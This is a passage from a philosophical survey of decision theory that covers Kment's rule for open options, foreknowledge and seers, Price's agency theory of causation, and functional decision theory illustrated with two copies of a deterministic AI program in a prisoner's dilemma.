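Kment shows that this rule agrees with EDT when the agent is certain that her choice is determined and with CDT when she is certain that it isn't. Let Det_A be the proposition that the unaffected facts settle whether she does A, by either necessitating it or ruling it out. Let EV be an option's utility according to EDT, and CV its utility according to the counterfactual version of CDT. In general,

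U(A) = Cr(Det_A | A is open) · EV(A | Det_A) + Cr(not Det_A | A is open) · CV(A | not Det_A)

EV(A | Det_A) is the utility EDT would assign to A if the agent were certain of Det_A, and CV(A | not Det_A) is the utility CDT would assign to A if she were certain that Det_A is false.

In the first of the proof's three parts, suppose that the agent is certain of Det_A. If the unaffected facts settle whether she does A and also leave A open, they must necessitate A. So A is open if and only if she does it, and assuming that A is open has the same effect on her credences as assuming that she does A. The rule therefore gives the same utility as EDT.

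Now suppose she is certain that Det_A is false. The unaffected facts then do not rule A out, so she is certain that A is open, and assuming that A is open changes none of her credences. Some possible worlds where she does A match every unaffected fact, and on Kment's account these are the closest worlds where she does A. The real value of A is therefore the value of what would happen if she did it, and the rule agrees with CDT.

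Finally, an agent who is unsure can make a separate estimate for each possibility and take a weighted average. She is estimating real value on the assumption that A is open, so the weights must be her credences on the same assumption. The weights can therefore differ between options, which matters in Kment's case with three blackboards.

### What the player should do

In Newcomb's problem, the recommendation now depends on whether the player thinks unaffected facts determine her choice. Assume she gives a credence of 0.5 to the million, and that whether her choice is determined is no evidence about which option she will take, about the contents of the box or about whether the oracle is right. Her utilities are

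| Credence that her choice is determined | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990,000 | 11,000 |
| 0.5 | 663,333 | 337,667 |
| 0 | 500,000 | 501,000 |

The first and last rows are the results of EDT and CDT. For the middle row, one-boxing is open if nothing determines her choice (credence 0.5) or if the facts determine that she one-boxes (credence 0.25). Given that one-boxing is open, her credence that her choice is determined is therefore 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3. One-boxing is worth 1/3 × 990,000 + 2/3 × 500,000, and two-boxing is worth 1/3 × 11,000 + 2/3 × 501,000.

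Whether the player should follow EDT or CDT does not depend on how reliable the oracle is. If she is certain that the facts determine her choice but only 90% confident in the oracle, Kment's rule still recommends one-boxing, which has an expected payoff of 900,000, compared with 101,000 for two-boxing. Selective CDT, which sets aside only outcomes that the agent can identify as violations of the laws, recommends two-boxing if she has no reason to think that the laws exclude a mistaken prediction. Kment has her assume that an option is open even when she cannot tell which outcomes the facts exclude.

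Kment says his theory gives the right results in both Newcomb's problem and Ahmed's cases, but this needs qualifying, because even a slight suspicion that the choice is predetermined favors one-boxing. With the same assumptions, a credence in determination of just over 0.2% is enough. At 1%, one-boxing is worth about $502,500 and two-boxing about $498,500. Assuming that one-boxing is open raises the player's credence that the million is there, and assuming that two-boxing is open lowers it. Each percentage point is worth $10,000, while the advantage of two-boxing is only $1,000. Kment's rule therefore recommends two-boxing only to players who are almost certain that nothing they can't affect settles their choice. Many people who have thought about determinism lack that certainty, and to them the rule recommends one-boxing, as EDT does.

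### A restricted principle of dominance

A two-boxer will reply that two-boxing pays $1,000 more whether or not the million is there, and that the player's choice doesn't affect whether it is there. Kment must therefore reject the dominance principle behind this reasoning, at least when the player's choice may be determined. He points out that the same principle recommends raising your arm in Ahmed's bet on the past, a recommendation he thinks is plainly wrong.

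Kment explains the failure by asking when dominance reasoning works. Suppose A has a better outcome than B in every state. A will have the higher utility if the agent gives each state the same weight when she assesses A as when she assesses B. EDT guarantees equal weights when neither option is evidence about the states, and CDT when the states would be the same whichever option she took. Kment's rule keeps CDT's condition and also requires that each state h satisfies

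Cr(h | A is open) = Cr(h | B is open) = Cr(h)

He calls the resulting principle Restricted Dominance. If the player is certain that nothing determines her choice, she is also certain that both options are open. Her credence that the box contains the million is then 0.5 whether she assumes that one-boxing is open or that two-boxing is, and the principle recommends two-boxing. If she is certain that the facts determine her choice, her credence is 0.99 on the assumption that one-boxing is open and 0.01 on the assumption that two-boxing is, so the principle does not apply.

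This shows that Kment can consistently reject the usual principle, but it gives a committed two-boxer little reason to follow him. She thinks only causal independence matters, and the contents of the box are as causally independent of her choice as before. The argument for the extra condition has to come from Ahmed's bet or from the idea that an excluded option has no value.

The rule is also in tension with Kment's reason for deferring to a better-informed self. Nozick argued for two-boxing on the grounds that the player knows she would two-box if she could see into the opaque box. A player who is certain that her choice is determined still knows this on Kment's rule, but the rule requires her to one-box before she looks.

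Kment can reply that the player should defer to the counterpart who knows all the unaffected facts, not to one who knows only what is in the box. The fully informed counterpart also knows which option the facts exclude, so she never judges that two-boxing is better than one-boxing. This position is consistent, but it makes deference a weaker idea than it first appeared. Learning more is supposed to improve one's judgment, but the player can foresee that learning just what is in the box would reverse hers, whatever the box contains.

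### Three blackboards

Kment's rule can also recommend denying a law that the agent thinks is probably true. Kment illustrates this with a version of Ahmed's bet on a deterministic law L, in which you must affirm or deny L and you care only about speaking truly. You are in a room with three blackboards, each with a message. You know that exactly one message is true and that a random device decided which board would carry it:

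| Board | Chance of being the true one | Message |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | L is true, and L and yesterday's state necessitate that you deny L |
| Second | 0.1 | L is true, and L and yesterday's state necessitate that you affirm L |
| Third | 0.3 | L is false, the laws are indeterministic, and there is a 1/7 chance that you affirm L |

Your credence in L is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. Your choice is no evidence about L, because the probability that you affirm L is 1/7 whether L is true or false. EDT therefore assigns a value of 0.7 to affirming L and 0.3 to denying it. A theory that holds the truth of L fixed gives the same values.

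On Kment's rule, you first assume that affirming L is open. This excludes the first board and leaves the second and third. L is true only if the second board is correct, so affirming it is worth 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1/4. You then assume that denying L is open, which excludes the second board and leaves the first and third. L is false only if the third board is correct, so denying it is worth 0.3 / (0.6 + 0.3) = 1/3. Denying L is worth more, so on this rule you should deny it.

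The crucial step is to keep the ratio of the second board's probability to the third's at 1 to 3 when you suppose that you affirm L. EDT changes this ratio. The second board guarantees that you affirm L and the third makes it unlikely, so affirming L is evidence for the second. Kment argues that anyone who rejects EDT's advice in Newcomb's problem should ignore this evidence, since your choice has no influence on which board carries the true message. An evidentialist will not accept this step, so the case cannot persuade her that the rule is right.

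Ahmed thinks that if two bets have the same prizes and you can't affect the propositions they are about, you should bet on the more probable proposition. This principle would forbid denying L here. In Kment's counterexample, you bet on P by raising your arm and on its negation by keeping it down, where P is again the proposition that the past and the laws determine that you keep it down. Even if you think P is probably true, it would be foolish to bet on it, because you would be sure to lose if you raised your arm. Kment's revised principle compares the probability of each proposition on the assumption that the bet on it is open.

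Denying L is less strange than it sounds. Most of your confidence in L comes from the first board, and if that board is right, you are not going to affirm L anyway. Only the third board leaves both options open, and if it is right, you speak truly by denying L. CDT with Lewis's rule also recommends denying L. Still, you know that you will speak truly with probability 0.7 if you affirm L and only 0.3 if you deny it. If your only aim were to say something true, that would be a strong reason to affirm L.

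The case also doesn't need the lopsided credences that Kment gives it. Suppose your credence in L is 0.6, and if L is true, it is equally likely to determine that you affirm it or that you deny it. If L is false, nothing determines your choice. Affirming L is worth 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.4), or about 0.43, and denying it is worth 0.4 / (0.3 + 0.4), or about 0.57. In this symmetrical version, the rule recommends affirming L only if your credence in it exceeds 2/3. The rule gives the expected answer in Ahmed's original case, where your evidence for L is very strong. But it differs from the natural policy of affirming whatever seems more likely, because evidence for a deterministic law is also evidence that one of your options is not open.

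### Almost determined and fully determined

The most serious objection to Kment's rule involves choices that the past and the laws almost determine. The player discussed earlier has a credence of 0.5 in the million and 99% confidence in the oracle. If she is certain that the unaffected facts give one of the two options a chance of 0.9999 just before she decides, without determining her choice, then both options are open, and Kment's rule gives 500,000 for one-boxing and 501,000 for two-boxing. If she is instead certain that those facts determine her choice, the rule gives 990,000 for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing.

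Kment describes a player who is certain at first that the chance of one option is 0.99, then that it is 0.999, and so on. The utilities of one-boxing and two-boxing remain at 500,000 and 501,000 however many nines she adds. When she becomes certain that her choice is fully determined, they jump to 990,000 and 11,000, and her best choice changes from two-boxing to one-boxing. Teddy Seidenfeld and Ahmed have raised objections of this kind. EDT and ordinary CDT avoid the jump because each gives the same advice at every stage.

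Kment replies that the jump follows from two plausible premises. The first is that the utilities depend heavily on the player's credence that the million is in the box, and the second is that she should assess each option on the assumption that it is open. As long as the facts don't determine her choice, both options are certainly open and this assumption makes no difference to her credences. Once she is certain that the facts determine her choice, the assumption that one-boxing is open implies that she will one-box, so her credence in the million on that assumption rises from 0.5 to 0.99. On the assumption that two-boxing is open, it falls from 0.5 to 0.01. These abrupt changes in her credences explain the jump in the utilities.

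The reply traces the jump to a real difference between an option with a tiny chance and one that the facts exclude, so the jump doesn't come from an arbitrary threshold. At 0.9999, the player has something to estimate because some possible world has all the same unaffected facts and contains the unlikely choice, whereas no such world exists under full determination.

But the reply assumes that this difference should matter so much to someone choosing between boxes, and that is the point at issue. An option with a chance of 0.0001 counts as fully open, just like one with a chance of 0.9999. Two-boxers base their advice on the fact that the player can't influence the contents of the box, which is equally true whether her choice is fully or almost fully determined. One-boxers rely on how strongly her choice indicates those contents, and her confidence in the oracle is also the same in both cases.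 Neither consideration supports changing her mind when her choice becomes fully determined.

The same jump affects the case that Kment uses to motivate his theory. Change Ahmed's bet on the past so that P is only the claim that yesterday's state and the laws gave keeping your arm down a chance of 0.9999. Suppose you are certain that if P is false, they gave raising it that chance, and you think the two possibilities equally likely. Both options are now open, so on Kment's rule, as on CDT, raising your arm is worth $9 more. Yet you expect to lose about $1 if you raise it and to win about $1 if you don't. Kment thinks that raising your arm in the original bet is self-undermining because you would be betting that you were determined not to do it. It is hard to see why that objection should stop applying entirely when there is one chance in ten thousand of an exception.

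A player who is unsure whether her choice is determined will not encounter the jump, because the weights in Kment's formula change continuously with her credence that it is. But they change steeply when that credence is low. If she starts out certain that the facts give one option a chance of 0.9999 without settling her choice, and then comes to think there is a 1% probability that they do settle it, she should switch from two-boxing to one-boxing. She could not easily tell these two possibilities apart by experimenting on her own choices, yet her decision would depend almost entirely on how much credence she gave to the facts settling her choice.

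## Foreknowledge and the deliberator's own standpoint

The facts that Kment tells an agent to hold fixed mostly concern the past and the laws. An agent might also learn something about the future, such as how her choice will turn out. Many philosophers have thought that CDT gives bad advice to agents with such foreknowledge. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow argues that foreknowledge raises no new problem for CDT.

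Gallow counts a belief about the future as foreknowledge only if the future events cause it. Knowing that it will snow in Toronto next winter does not qualify, because that knowledge comes from past winters. Foreknowledge would have to come from someone like a seer, who perceives what will happen much as other people remember what has happened. There may be no seers, but someone could have good reason to think she had met one, and a decision theory should be able to guide her choices.

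### A coin that will land tails

Someone is about to toss a fair coin. For $50 you can buy a bet that pays $150 if it lands heads, so you would gain $100 or lose $50. Before you decide, a seer tells you that it will land tails. You should obviously refuse the bet.

Lewis's version of CDT appears to recommend betting. It weights the value of each outcome of an option by the chance that outcome would have if you chose the option. The coin is fair whatever you do, so betting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = $25 and refusing is worth nothing. The prophecy can't change this result, because betting is worth $25 in every world you consider, including those where the coin lands tails.

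Spencer responds that if you know the coin will land tails, the chance of tails is no longer 50%. Gallow thinks the coin is still fair and that the theory's method for supposing an action is mistaken. As with bets on the laws, he holds fixed whatever your choice doesn't influence, a rule he calls Causal Independence. The coin would therefore land tails whether or not you bet, and since you know this, betting is worth −$50.

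A weaker repair, which philosophers call Strong Centering, says only that if you do in fact choose an option, the world that would result from choosing it is the actual one. Let p be your credence that you will bet. In the worlds where you bet, you lose $50. In those where you don't, this repair alone leaves the value of betting at $25. Betting is then worth

−50p + 25(1 − p) = 25 − 75p

so CDT would tell you to bet whenever p is below 1/3, although you know that you would lose. Gallow accepts Strong Centering but needs Causal Independence as well.

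Gallow's defense therefore doesn't cover every version of CDT. He keeps the formula, in which an option's utility is the expected value of what it would bring about, and blames theories of supposition for the bad advice about the coin. This division is reasonable, but the formula can't rank options without a theory of supposition. Lewis's theory, as he stated it, still faces a problem here.

### When your choice affects what the seer saw

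In another of Gallow's cases, you must toss either a black coin or a white one. The black coin has a 2/3 chance of landing heads, and the white coin has a 2/3 chance of landing tails. If you toss the black coin, you win $90 on heads and lose $90 on tails. If you toss the white one, you neither win nor lose money. The seer tells you that the coin you toss will land tails.

It is tempting to conclude that you should avoid the black coin. But the prophecy doesn't tell you that you will get tails whichever coin you toss. If you toss the white coin, the seer's news was about the white coin, and tossing the black one instead would have been worth 2/3 × 90 − 1/3 × 90 = $30. If you toss the black coin, it lands tails and you lose $90. With p as your credence that you will toss the black coin, its utility is

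−90p + 30(1 − p) = 30 − 120p

and the utility of tossing the white coin is 0. CDT recommends black if p is below 1/4 and white if p is above it. As you become confident of either choice, the other one looks better, just as when Death's appointment book names the city you will visit.

The reverse happens to a pauper who is going into battle tomorrow. He can spend his life savings on armor, which would raise his chance of surviving from 10% to 90%. The seer tells him that he will survive. Gallow assigns a value of 11 to surviving with his savings, 10 to surviving without them, 1 to dying with them and 0 to dying without them. If p is the pauper's credence that he will buy the armor, the utilities are

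buying: 10p + 9(1 − p) = 9 + p

not buying: 2p + 11(1 − p) = 11 − 9p

So he should buy the armor if p is above 1/5 and keep his savings if p is below 1/5. If he buys it, the armor probably saves his life, which is why he can't reason that he will survive anyway.

Gallow considers it a defect of CDT that its advice depends on what you expect to do. But the defect is an old one, since it also arises in the case of Death's appointment book, which involves no foreknowledge. Gallow also thinks CDT compares the options correctly. A friend who saw you toss the white coin would say you had passed up a good bet, and one who saw you toss the black coin would say you had thrown away $90. This seems right, but it is little help while you are still deciding, because the friend will say you chose the worse coin whichever one you toss.

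The seer might even foretell the choice itself. Suppose you can have $1 or $100, and she says you will take the $1. You should still take the $100. Gallow compares the opposite view to the reasoning of a man who knows he will sleep through an important meeting and concludes that he has no reason to get up, since he will miss it anyway. He may know that he will miss it, but if he got up, he would no longer know this. Similarly, if you took the $100, either the seer would have said something else or she would have been wrong.

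Gallow uses this kind of case against a theory of Stern's that has agents hold their foreknowledge fixed. Suppose the seer says you will be $100 richer in ten minutes. If you hold this fixed while supposing that you take the $1, taking the $1 looks as good as taking the $100, so the theory permits taking the $1. Kment's rule doesn't have this consequence, because your decision affects how much you will have in ten minutes, so the rule doesn't hold that amount fixed.

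### A sticker that brings good news

The disagreement between EDT and CDT returns when the seer's news connects your choice with something you can't influence. On Christmas Eve there are two wrapped gifts under the tree, one for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. You must put a decorative sticker on one of them. The seer says that the gift you put the sticker on contains the toy. You care only about getting the toy, which is worth 1 to you.

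EDT assigns a value of 1 to putting the sticker on your own gift and 0 to putting it on your sister's. CDT is indifferent, because the sticker doesn't change what is in either gift. Hitchcock has proposed a theory that usually agrees with CDT but agrees with EDT here. Gallow traces the difference to whether you learn the prophecy before or after supposing the action. Say that before the prophecy you thought the four combinations of toy and sticker equally likely. In CDT, you learn the prophecy first, which leaves two equally likely possibilities: you have the toy and the sticker, or your sister has both. When you then suppose that you put the sticker on your own gift, you keep the contents of the gifts fixed in each possibility, so your credence that you have the toy is 1/2. In Hitchcock's theory, you suppose the action first and then take the prophecy into account. If the sticker is on your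 gift and the prophecy is true, you certainly have the toy.

Gallow sides with CDT. Suppose your sister has the sticker. She values the toy at $100, and putting the sticker on her own gift will cost her $90. If you had looked inside the gifts, you would think she was wasting her money by paying for this, whichever gift held the toy.

We can imagine 400 people in this situation, with a random device placing each sticker, so that 100 people are in each of the four combinations. The seer tells 200 of them that the gift with the sticker contains the toy, and tells the other 200 that it contains the coal. Among those who hear the first message, everyone with the sticker on their own gift gets the toy, and nobody else does. But among all 400, exactly half of those with the sticker on their own gift get the toy, and so do exactly half of those without it. The connection between the sticker and the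 toy appears only because the seer's message selects certain people. An evidentialist can fairly reply that you know you are one of those people.

### Causation as a guide for deliberators

Gallow counts Huw Price among the philosophers who would say that the sticker does influence what is in the gift. Price starts from Lewis's view that what we know about chances should normally determine our credences, but that someone with a crystal ball should believe the crystal ball instead. *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (Price 2011) argues that this advice is hard to combine with CDT.

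In Price's central case, God offers you a free bet on a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | $100 | $0 |
| Bet on tails | $0 | $50 |

Satan, who has a crystal ball, truthfully adds that when you bet, the coin lands tails about 99% of the time. Based on the chances, a bet on heads is worth $50 and a bet on tails $25, but based on Satan's information, they are worth $1 and $49.50. If you have to bet, Lewis's view of crystal balls supports betting on tails.

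Suppose you may also decline to bet. Satan's 99% is then only your credence in tails *given* that you bet, but Lewis's CDT requires credences that are not conditional on your action. Price thinks the only such credence available is 0.5, so CDT recommends heads. But it would be strange if the right bet changed because you gained the option of refusing free money.

A causal decision theorist has an answer if the agent can have credences about her own choice. If her credence that she will bet is p, her overall credence in tails is 0.99p + 0.5(1 − p). If she also holds fixed how the coin lands, as Gallow recommends, tails is the better bet when her credence in tails is above 2/3, which requires p to be above about 0.34. She has every reason to bet, so p should be close to 1, and CDT therefore recommends tails in both versions. Price can resist this answer only because he doubts that people have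 such credences while they deliberate.

The answer doesn't help with another version with the payoffs of Newcomb's problem. Tomorrow the opaque box will contain $1,000,000 if a fair coin lands tails at midnight, and nothing if it lands heads. You may also take $1,000. Satan says that the coin lands tails in 99% of cases where people leave the $1,000 and heads in 99% of cases where they take it. As in the original problem, EDT recommends leaving the $1,000 and CDT recommends taking it, since your choice doesn't seem to influence the coin.

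Price's solution is to change what counts as influence. He borrows the idea from the philosopher Ned Hall, who treats chance as an expert on what to believe given one's evidence, so that a reliable crystal ball shows that the chances were not what they seemed. Price proposes that B is causally dependent on A if and only if an expert agent who was working out the expected value of bringing A about would take

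P(B | A) ≠ P(B)

where the probabilities are those appropriate to someone who is deliberating about A. On this view, leaving the $1,000 influences how the coin lands, and one-boxing influences the oracle's earlier prediction. CDT and EDT then both recommend one-boxing. A two-boxer can no longer say that the one-boxer would have been $1,000 richer if she had taken both boxes. If she had, Price says, she would have lost the million.

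Price and Liu (2018) note in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists* that CDT itself recommends one-boxing if declining the $1,000 causes the million to have been there. The dispute is about whether the million could depend on your choice in that way. Price and Liu distinguish an objectivist view, on which it is rational to do A to get B because A causes B, from a subjectivist view, on which A counts as a cause of B because it is rational to do A to get B. CDT is usually understood as objectivist because, although it uses the agent's beliefs, those beliefs are about causal relations that hold regardless of what she thinks.

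Price's view doesn't treat every correlation as causal. Suppose a gene makes people likely to smoke and also likely to get cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. To an observer, someone's smoking is evidence that she has the gene. Price asks what would happen if a random device decided who smoked. The gene would then be equally common among smokers and non-smokers, so smoking is no evidence of the gene for someone who is deliberating, and Price's view doesn't imply that she could rid herself of the gene by not smoking.

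If the oracle in Newcomb's problem could foresee even random choices, people whom the device assigned to one-boxing would still get rich, and Price would one-box. But he expects any realistic predictor to fail at this, and in that case he recommends two-boxing. His test is less clear in the sticker case. When the stickers are placed at random, they have no connection with the toy across all 400 people, but the connection is perfect among those who have heard that the sticker is on the toy. Which group matters depends on whether the expert's evidence includes the prophecy.

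Price also challenges objectivists. Lewis said that nobody should call a feature of reality "chance" without showing how knowledge of it could constrain rational credence. Price asks two-boxers to show, in the same way, why causal dependence as they understand it should constrain decisions. If they just insist that it does, he thinks they are like someone who bets on heads because the coin is fair, even though a reliable crystal ball shows tails. The challenge is fair, but two-boxers can reply with Gallow's example of your sister's $90, which is meant to show that good news about a fact isn't worth paying for if the payment does nothing to bring the fact about.

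### Predicting one's own choice

Price cites Frank Ramsey to explain why a deliberator should treat her choice as if a random device had made it. Ramsey wrote that "my present action is an ultimate and the only ultimate contingency." Price takes this to mean that deliberators treat their free actions as probabilistically independent of everything except their effects.

Levi and Spohn hold the stronger view that an observer can predict what I will do, but I cannot while I am still deciding. Wlodek Rabinowicz, who opposes this view, summed it up in the phrase "deliberation crowds out prediction". Price supports the view with an argument from Michael Dummett's work on influencing the past. If I learn some earlier fact that is supposed to show what I will do, I could choose to do the opposite and so break the connection. So while I am deliberating, I can't consistently take my action to be correlated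 with anything I could know before I decide.

Joyce's view is more moderate. He says that an agent's beliefs about her own free actions "provide evidence for their own truth". If I become confident that I will raise my arm, that confidence can help lead me to raise it. Jenann Ismael makes a similar point by comparison with promises, since someone who says "I promise" makes her statement true by saying it. Price reports that Joyce was replying to Richard Jeffrey, who had objected that players in Newcomb's problem know too much about what they will do to have a real choice. Joyce's point also offers an answer to Levi. A deliberator may have beliefs about what she will do while being free to override other people's evidence about it.

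The claim that I can't have credences about my own action is different from the claim that such credences shouldn't guide me. If I can't have them, EDT's formula is undefined, and so is CDT's advice about the black and white coins, because the utility of tossing the black coin is 30 − 120p. If I can have them but they shouldn't guide me, both formulas are defined, and p shouldn't affect which option is best. CDT meets this condition in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, but not in the case of the two coins. Gallow's remark that a permission shouldn't disappear because someone acts on it supports only the second claim.

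The second claim is also more plausible. The man in bed can be nearly certain that he will miss his meeting, but this gives him no reason to miss it. The argument about breaking the connection shows that he doesn't have to comply with a prediction, but it doesn't rule out his thinking that the prediction is probably right.

In *A Deliberative Account of Causation*, Fernandes (2016) argues that an agent can deliberate only if her beliefs don't settle how she will decide, but her decision does settle what she will do. Fernandes uses this condition to explain why it is rational for the agent to regard herself as free, even if the past and the laws determine her decision. The condition also seems to allow her to think one decision more likely than another, as long as her beliefs don't settle which she will make. Fernandes rejects the accounts of Joyce, Ismael and David Velleman, on which a deliberator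 is justified in forming beliefs that her evidence doesn't constrain. She argues that these accounts implicitly rely on an ability to believe things at will.

Treating one's choice as open doesn't settle whether to follow EDT or CDT. Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour suggested that the two theories agree about how to choose and disagree only about whether a choice is an intervention that interrupts the usual causes. Gallow replies that the sticker case is a counterexample. Even if your will interrupts every earlier influence on where you put the sticker, the prophecy still makes putting it on your own gift good news, so EDT recommends doing so while CDT remains indifferent.

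### What counts as an option

If freedom is a matter of what an agent believes, her options might be too. Suppose a man is deciding whether to leave a room and doesn't know that the door is locked. He can rationally decide to leave, although he will fail. A woman in the next room wrongly believes that her door is locked. She could leave, but it would be unfair to call her irrational for not considering it. So an account of rational choice should start with the actions the agent believes are available to her.

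The objective "ought" applies only to options that are in fact available. If the building is on fire, the woman ought to leave whether or not she knows that she can. The man's decision to leave is rational, but if he can't leave, it isn't true that he ought to. An action has to be available in both senses only when we ask whether a rational choice was also the best one the agent could have made.

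Determinism makes "available in fact" ambiguous. If it means "compatible with the past and the laws", nobody ever has more than one option. If it means that the agent would succeed if she decided to act, the woman can leave and the man can't, whatever the past and the laws determine. We use the second meaning when we ask whether a door is locked. Kment's open options are available in the first sense.

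Price raises a hard case in which both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. The player can see the million, and she has heard that it is almost always there for people who leave the $1,000 and almost never for people who take it. Price asks whether she can believe this and also believe that she has a choice. Fernandes's condition suggests that she can still deliberate if the oracle is fallible, because seeing the million makes it very likely that she will leave the $1,000 but doesn't settle it. If she is certain that the oracle is right, seeing the million settles what she will do, so she has nothing left to decide.

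### Can such a relation explain why choices succeed?

Price's proposal belongs to the tradition of agency theories of causation, which explain causes as means that a free agent could use to bring about their effects. In a 1993 paper that Price quotes, he and Peter Menzies write that people have access to the world as agents as well as observers, and that empiricists who forget this are too strict about causation. On Fernandes's related account, taking an umbrella is a cause of staying dry if and only if deciding to take it *in order to* stay dry would be good grounds for believing that one will stay dry.

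If determinism is true, Price's definition does seem to imply, as Ahmed pointed out in reply to the agency theory, that everything we do causally influences the distant past. A random device would be subject to the same laws, so whenever it led Suzie to raise her hand, the distant past would still have been one that determined this. But the influence would extend only to extremely specific facts about the past, which hardly anyone has reason to care about without a bet like Ahmed's.

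Ahmed (2013), in *Causal Decision Theory and the agent's perspective*, objects that distinguishing an agent's perspective from an observer's leads to dynamic inconsistency, which means planning to do one thing and then, with no relevant new information, choosing another. Smoking might seem to be an example, but an agency theorist can deny that your plans conflict. On Monday you think about Friday as an observer would, so you hope you won't smoke, because smoking would be evidence of the gene. On Friday you deliberate, no longer treat smoking as evidence, and smoke. But locking up your cigarettes on Monday would also be your own action, so when deliberating about it you wouldn't treat it as evidence that you lacked the gene. On Monday, then, you would be glad to learn that you weren't going to smoke, but you would have no reason to stop yourself.

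A further objection is that a relation that depends on a deliberator's standpoint can't explain why her choices succeed. Someone who takes an umbrella stays dry because it keeps the rain off, whatever evidence she has. Because umbrellas work, her decision is good evidence that she will stay dry, so it seems backwards to explain causation in terms of that evidence.

The best answer is that the deliberator's standpoint determines which relations we call causal, while the physical world determines where those relations hold. Price says there were causal dependencies before there were agents, just as Lewis thought there were chances before anyone had credences. Price compares causal information to a warning that the animal in the bushes is dangerous. We use the word "dangerous" to pick out what matters to people who might get hurt, but whether the animal can hurt them depends on physical features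 such as its claws.

Fernandes explains why physics alone might not identify causes. If 26 billiard balls are bouncing off one another, we can use Newton's laws to calculate the positions and velocities of all 26 at one time from those at another. But the laws don't identify ball A as the cause of ball B's motion. We can't even calculate B's later motion from the motions of A and B alone, since any of the other balls might have got in the way. On Fernandes's view, A counts as a cause because of how deciding to move A would bear on what B will do, but the collision still explains B's motion.

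This answer works well for umbrellas and billiard balls, where a physical process connects the action with the result, but less well for the sticker. Suppose you put the sticker on your own gift and find the toy inside. The toy is there because Santa put it there, not because of the sticker. If an agency theorist counts the sticker as a cause, she has a cause that doesn't explain your success. She could exclude the sticker by saying that an ideal deliberator would ignore the seer's message, but then she needs a reason for ignoring it that doesn't already assume that the sticker has no influence on the toy.

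## Two copies of one program

Two copies of a deterministic program that receive the same input will give the same output, however far apart they run. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses this fact in *Can you control the past?*, in the case he finds most convincing against CDT. Intuitions about reliable oracles and seers are easy to distrust because nobody has met one, but people copy computer programs every day.

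You are a deterministic AI system, and you want money only for yourself. Someone makes a perfect copy of you, moves it far away and shows both of you exactly the same simulated room. Each of you must either send the other $1,000,000 (cooperate) or take $1,000 for yourself (defect). Your payoffs are:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

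This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each of you gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but you both get more if you both cooperate than if you both defect. It also has the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the copy's choice in place of the oracle's prediction.

The copy is so far away that no signal from you could reach it before it chooses. CDT therefore uses the same credence that the copy cooperates whether you cooperate or defect. Whatever that credence is, defecting is worth $1,000 more, just as two-boxing is, so on CDT you should defect. The copy reasons in the same way, and you each get $1,000. You are certain that the copy does whatever you do, so on EDT cooperating is worth $1,000,000 and defecting $1,000.

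The copy doesn't have to be perfect. Carlsmith also considers cases where the copy has small errors, or where you wear a blue hat and it wears a red one. EDT still recommends cooperating if you are more than 50.05% confident that you and the copy will choose the same way, which is the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem.

### One computation, two outputs

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, recommend cooperating for a different reason. In functional decision theory (FDT), an agent treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function that takes her beliefs and goals as input and returns an action. She asks which output would lead to the best outcome. Here, the same function produces both your action and your copy's. If it returns "cooperate", you both cooperate and you get $1,000,000. If it returns "defect", you both defect and you get $1,000.

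Yudkowsky and Soares say that two physical systems "subjunctively depend" on a function if both compute it. For example, if a calculator shows 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, you can be confident that a working calculator on the other side of the world would show 7336 too. This doesn't require a common cause, since humans and aliens could have discovered arithmetic independently. But if both calculators happen to be pink, their colors don't depend on each other in this way, because one would still be pink if the owner of the other had bought a green calculator instead.

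FDT can use almost the same formula as the version of CDT that represents a choice as an intervention. That version intervenes on your action, so the copy's choice stays as it was. FDT intervenes on the output of the function F that you are computing, and the actions of both copies change with it:

U_CDT(A) = Σ_S P(S | do(action = A)) · V(A ∧ S)

U_FDT(A) = Σ_S P(S | do(F = A)) · V(A ∧ S)

Here S ranges over states such as "the copy cooperates", and "do" marks the intervention. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) summarizes the difference with the slogan "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action."

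Soares and Levinstein use a case called XOR Blackmail to distinguish FDT from EDT. You have heard a rumor that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether the rumor is true. She sends you a letter if and only if either there are no termites and you will pay her $1,000 on receiving it, or there are termites and you will not pay. The letter explains all this, and you have just received one.

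If you pay, you can conclude that there are no termites, and if you refuse, that there are. Paying is therefore worth −$1,000 under EDT and refusing −$1,000,000, so EDT recommends paying. But whether a house has termites does not depend on its owner's decision function. Suppose 1% of houses have them. People who would pay lose 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990 on average, because they get a letter whenever their house is sound. People who would refuse lose $10,000 on average. They get a letter only when they have termites, but they would have had them anyway. FDT recommends refusing, as CDT does.

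### Carlsmith on control

Carlsmith concludes from the case of the copies that you can control events you have no causal influence on. If each room contains a whiteboard, you can make words appear on the copy's board by writing them on your own. If someone offered you ten million dollars to make the two boards differ, you would fail however hard you tried. In this sense, he says, the copy is your puppet, though you are equally its puppet.

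Carlsmith extends the argument to the past. Suppose that someone copied you on Monday and that you choose on Friday. Your state on Monday, together with your program and its inputs, already settled what you would do. A familiar argument against free will says that you therefore can't be free to choose either option, because you would then be free to choose the past. Carlsmith thinks that people can choose freely even if the past determines their choices, so he reverses the argument. Since you are free to choose, you must in some sense be free to choose what your Monday state leads to. After choosing, you could check this by running an untouched copy of your Monday state on the same inputs. It would do what you did.

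Carlsmith doesn't claim that you change the past, since what happened on Monday doesn't switch from one thing to another. But in a deterministic world, you can't change the future in that sense either, and people still talk about controlling it.

The argument gives better support for the claim that you control what your program outputs than for the claim that you control what happened on Monday. A printout of your memory on Monday would be a long list of ones and zeros. If you had read it, you could hardly think that the fortieth digit was up to you. You might still think that what all those digits lead to was up to you, but that is a mathematical fact about the program, not an event on Monday. If you haven't read the printout, you can learn something about the digits from your choice, but a causalist will say that this is only evidence.

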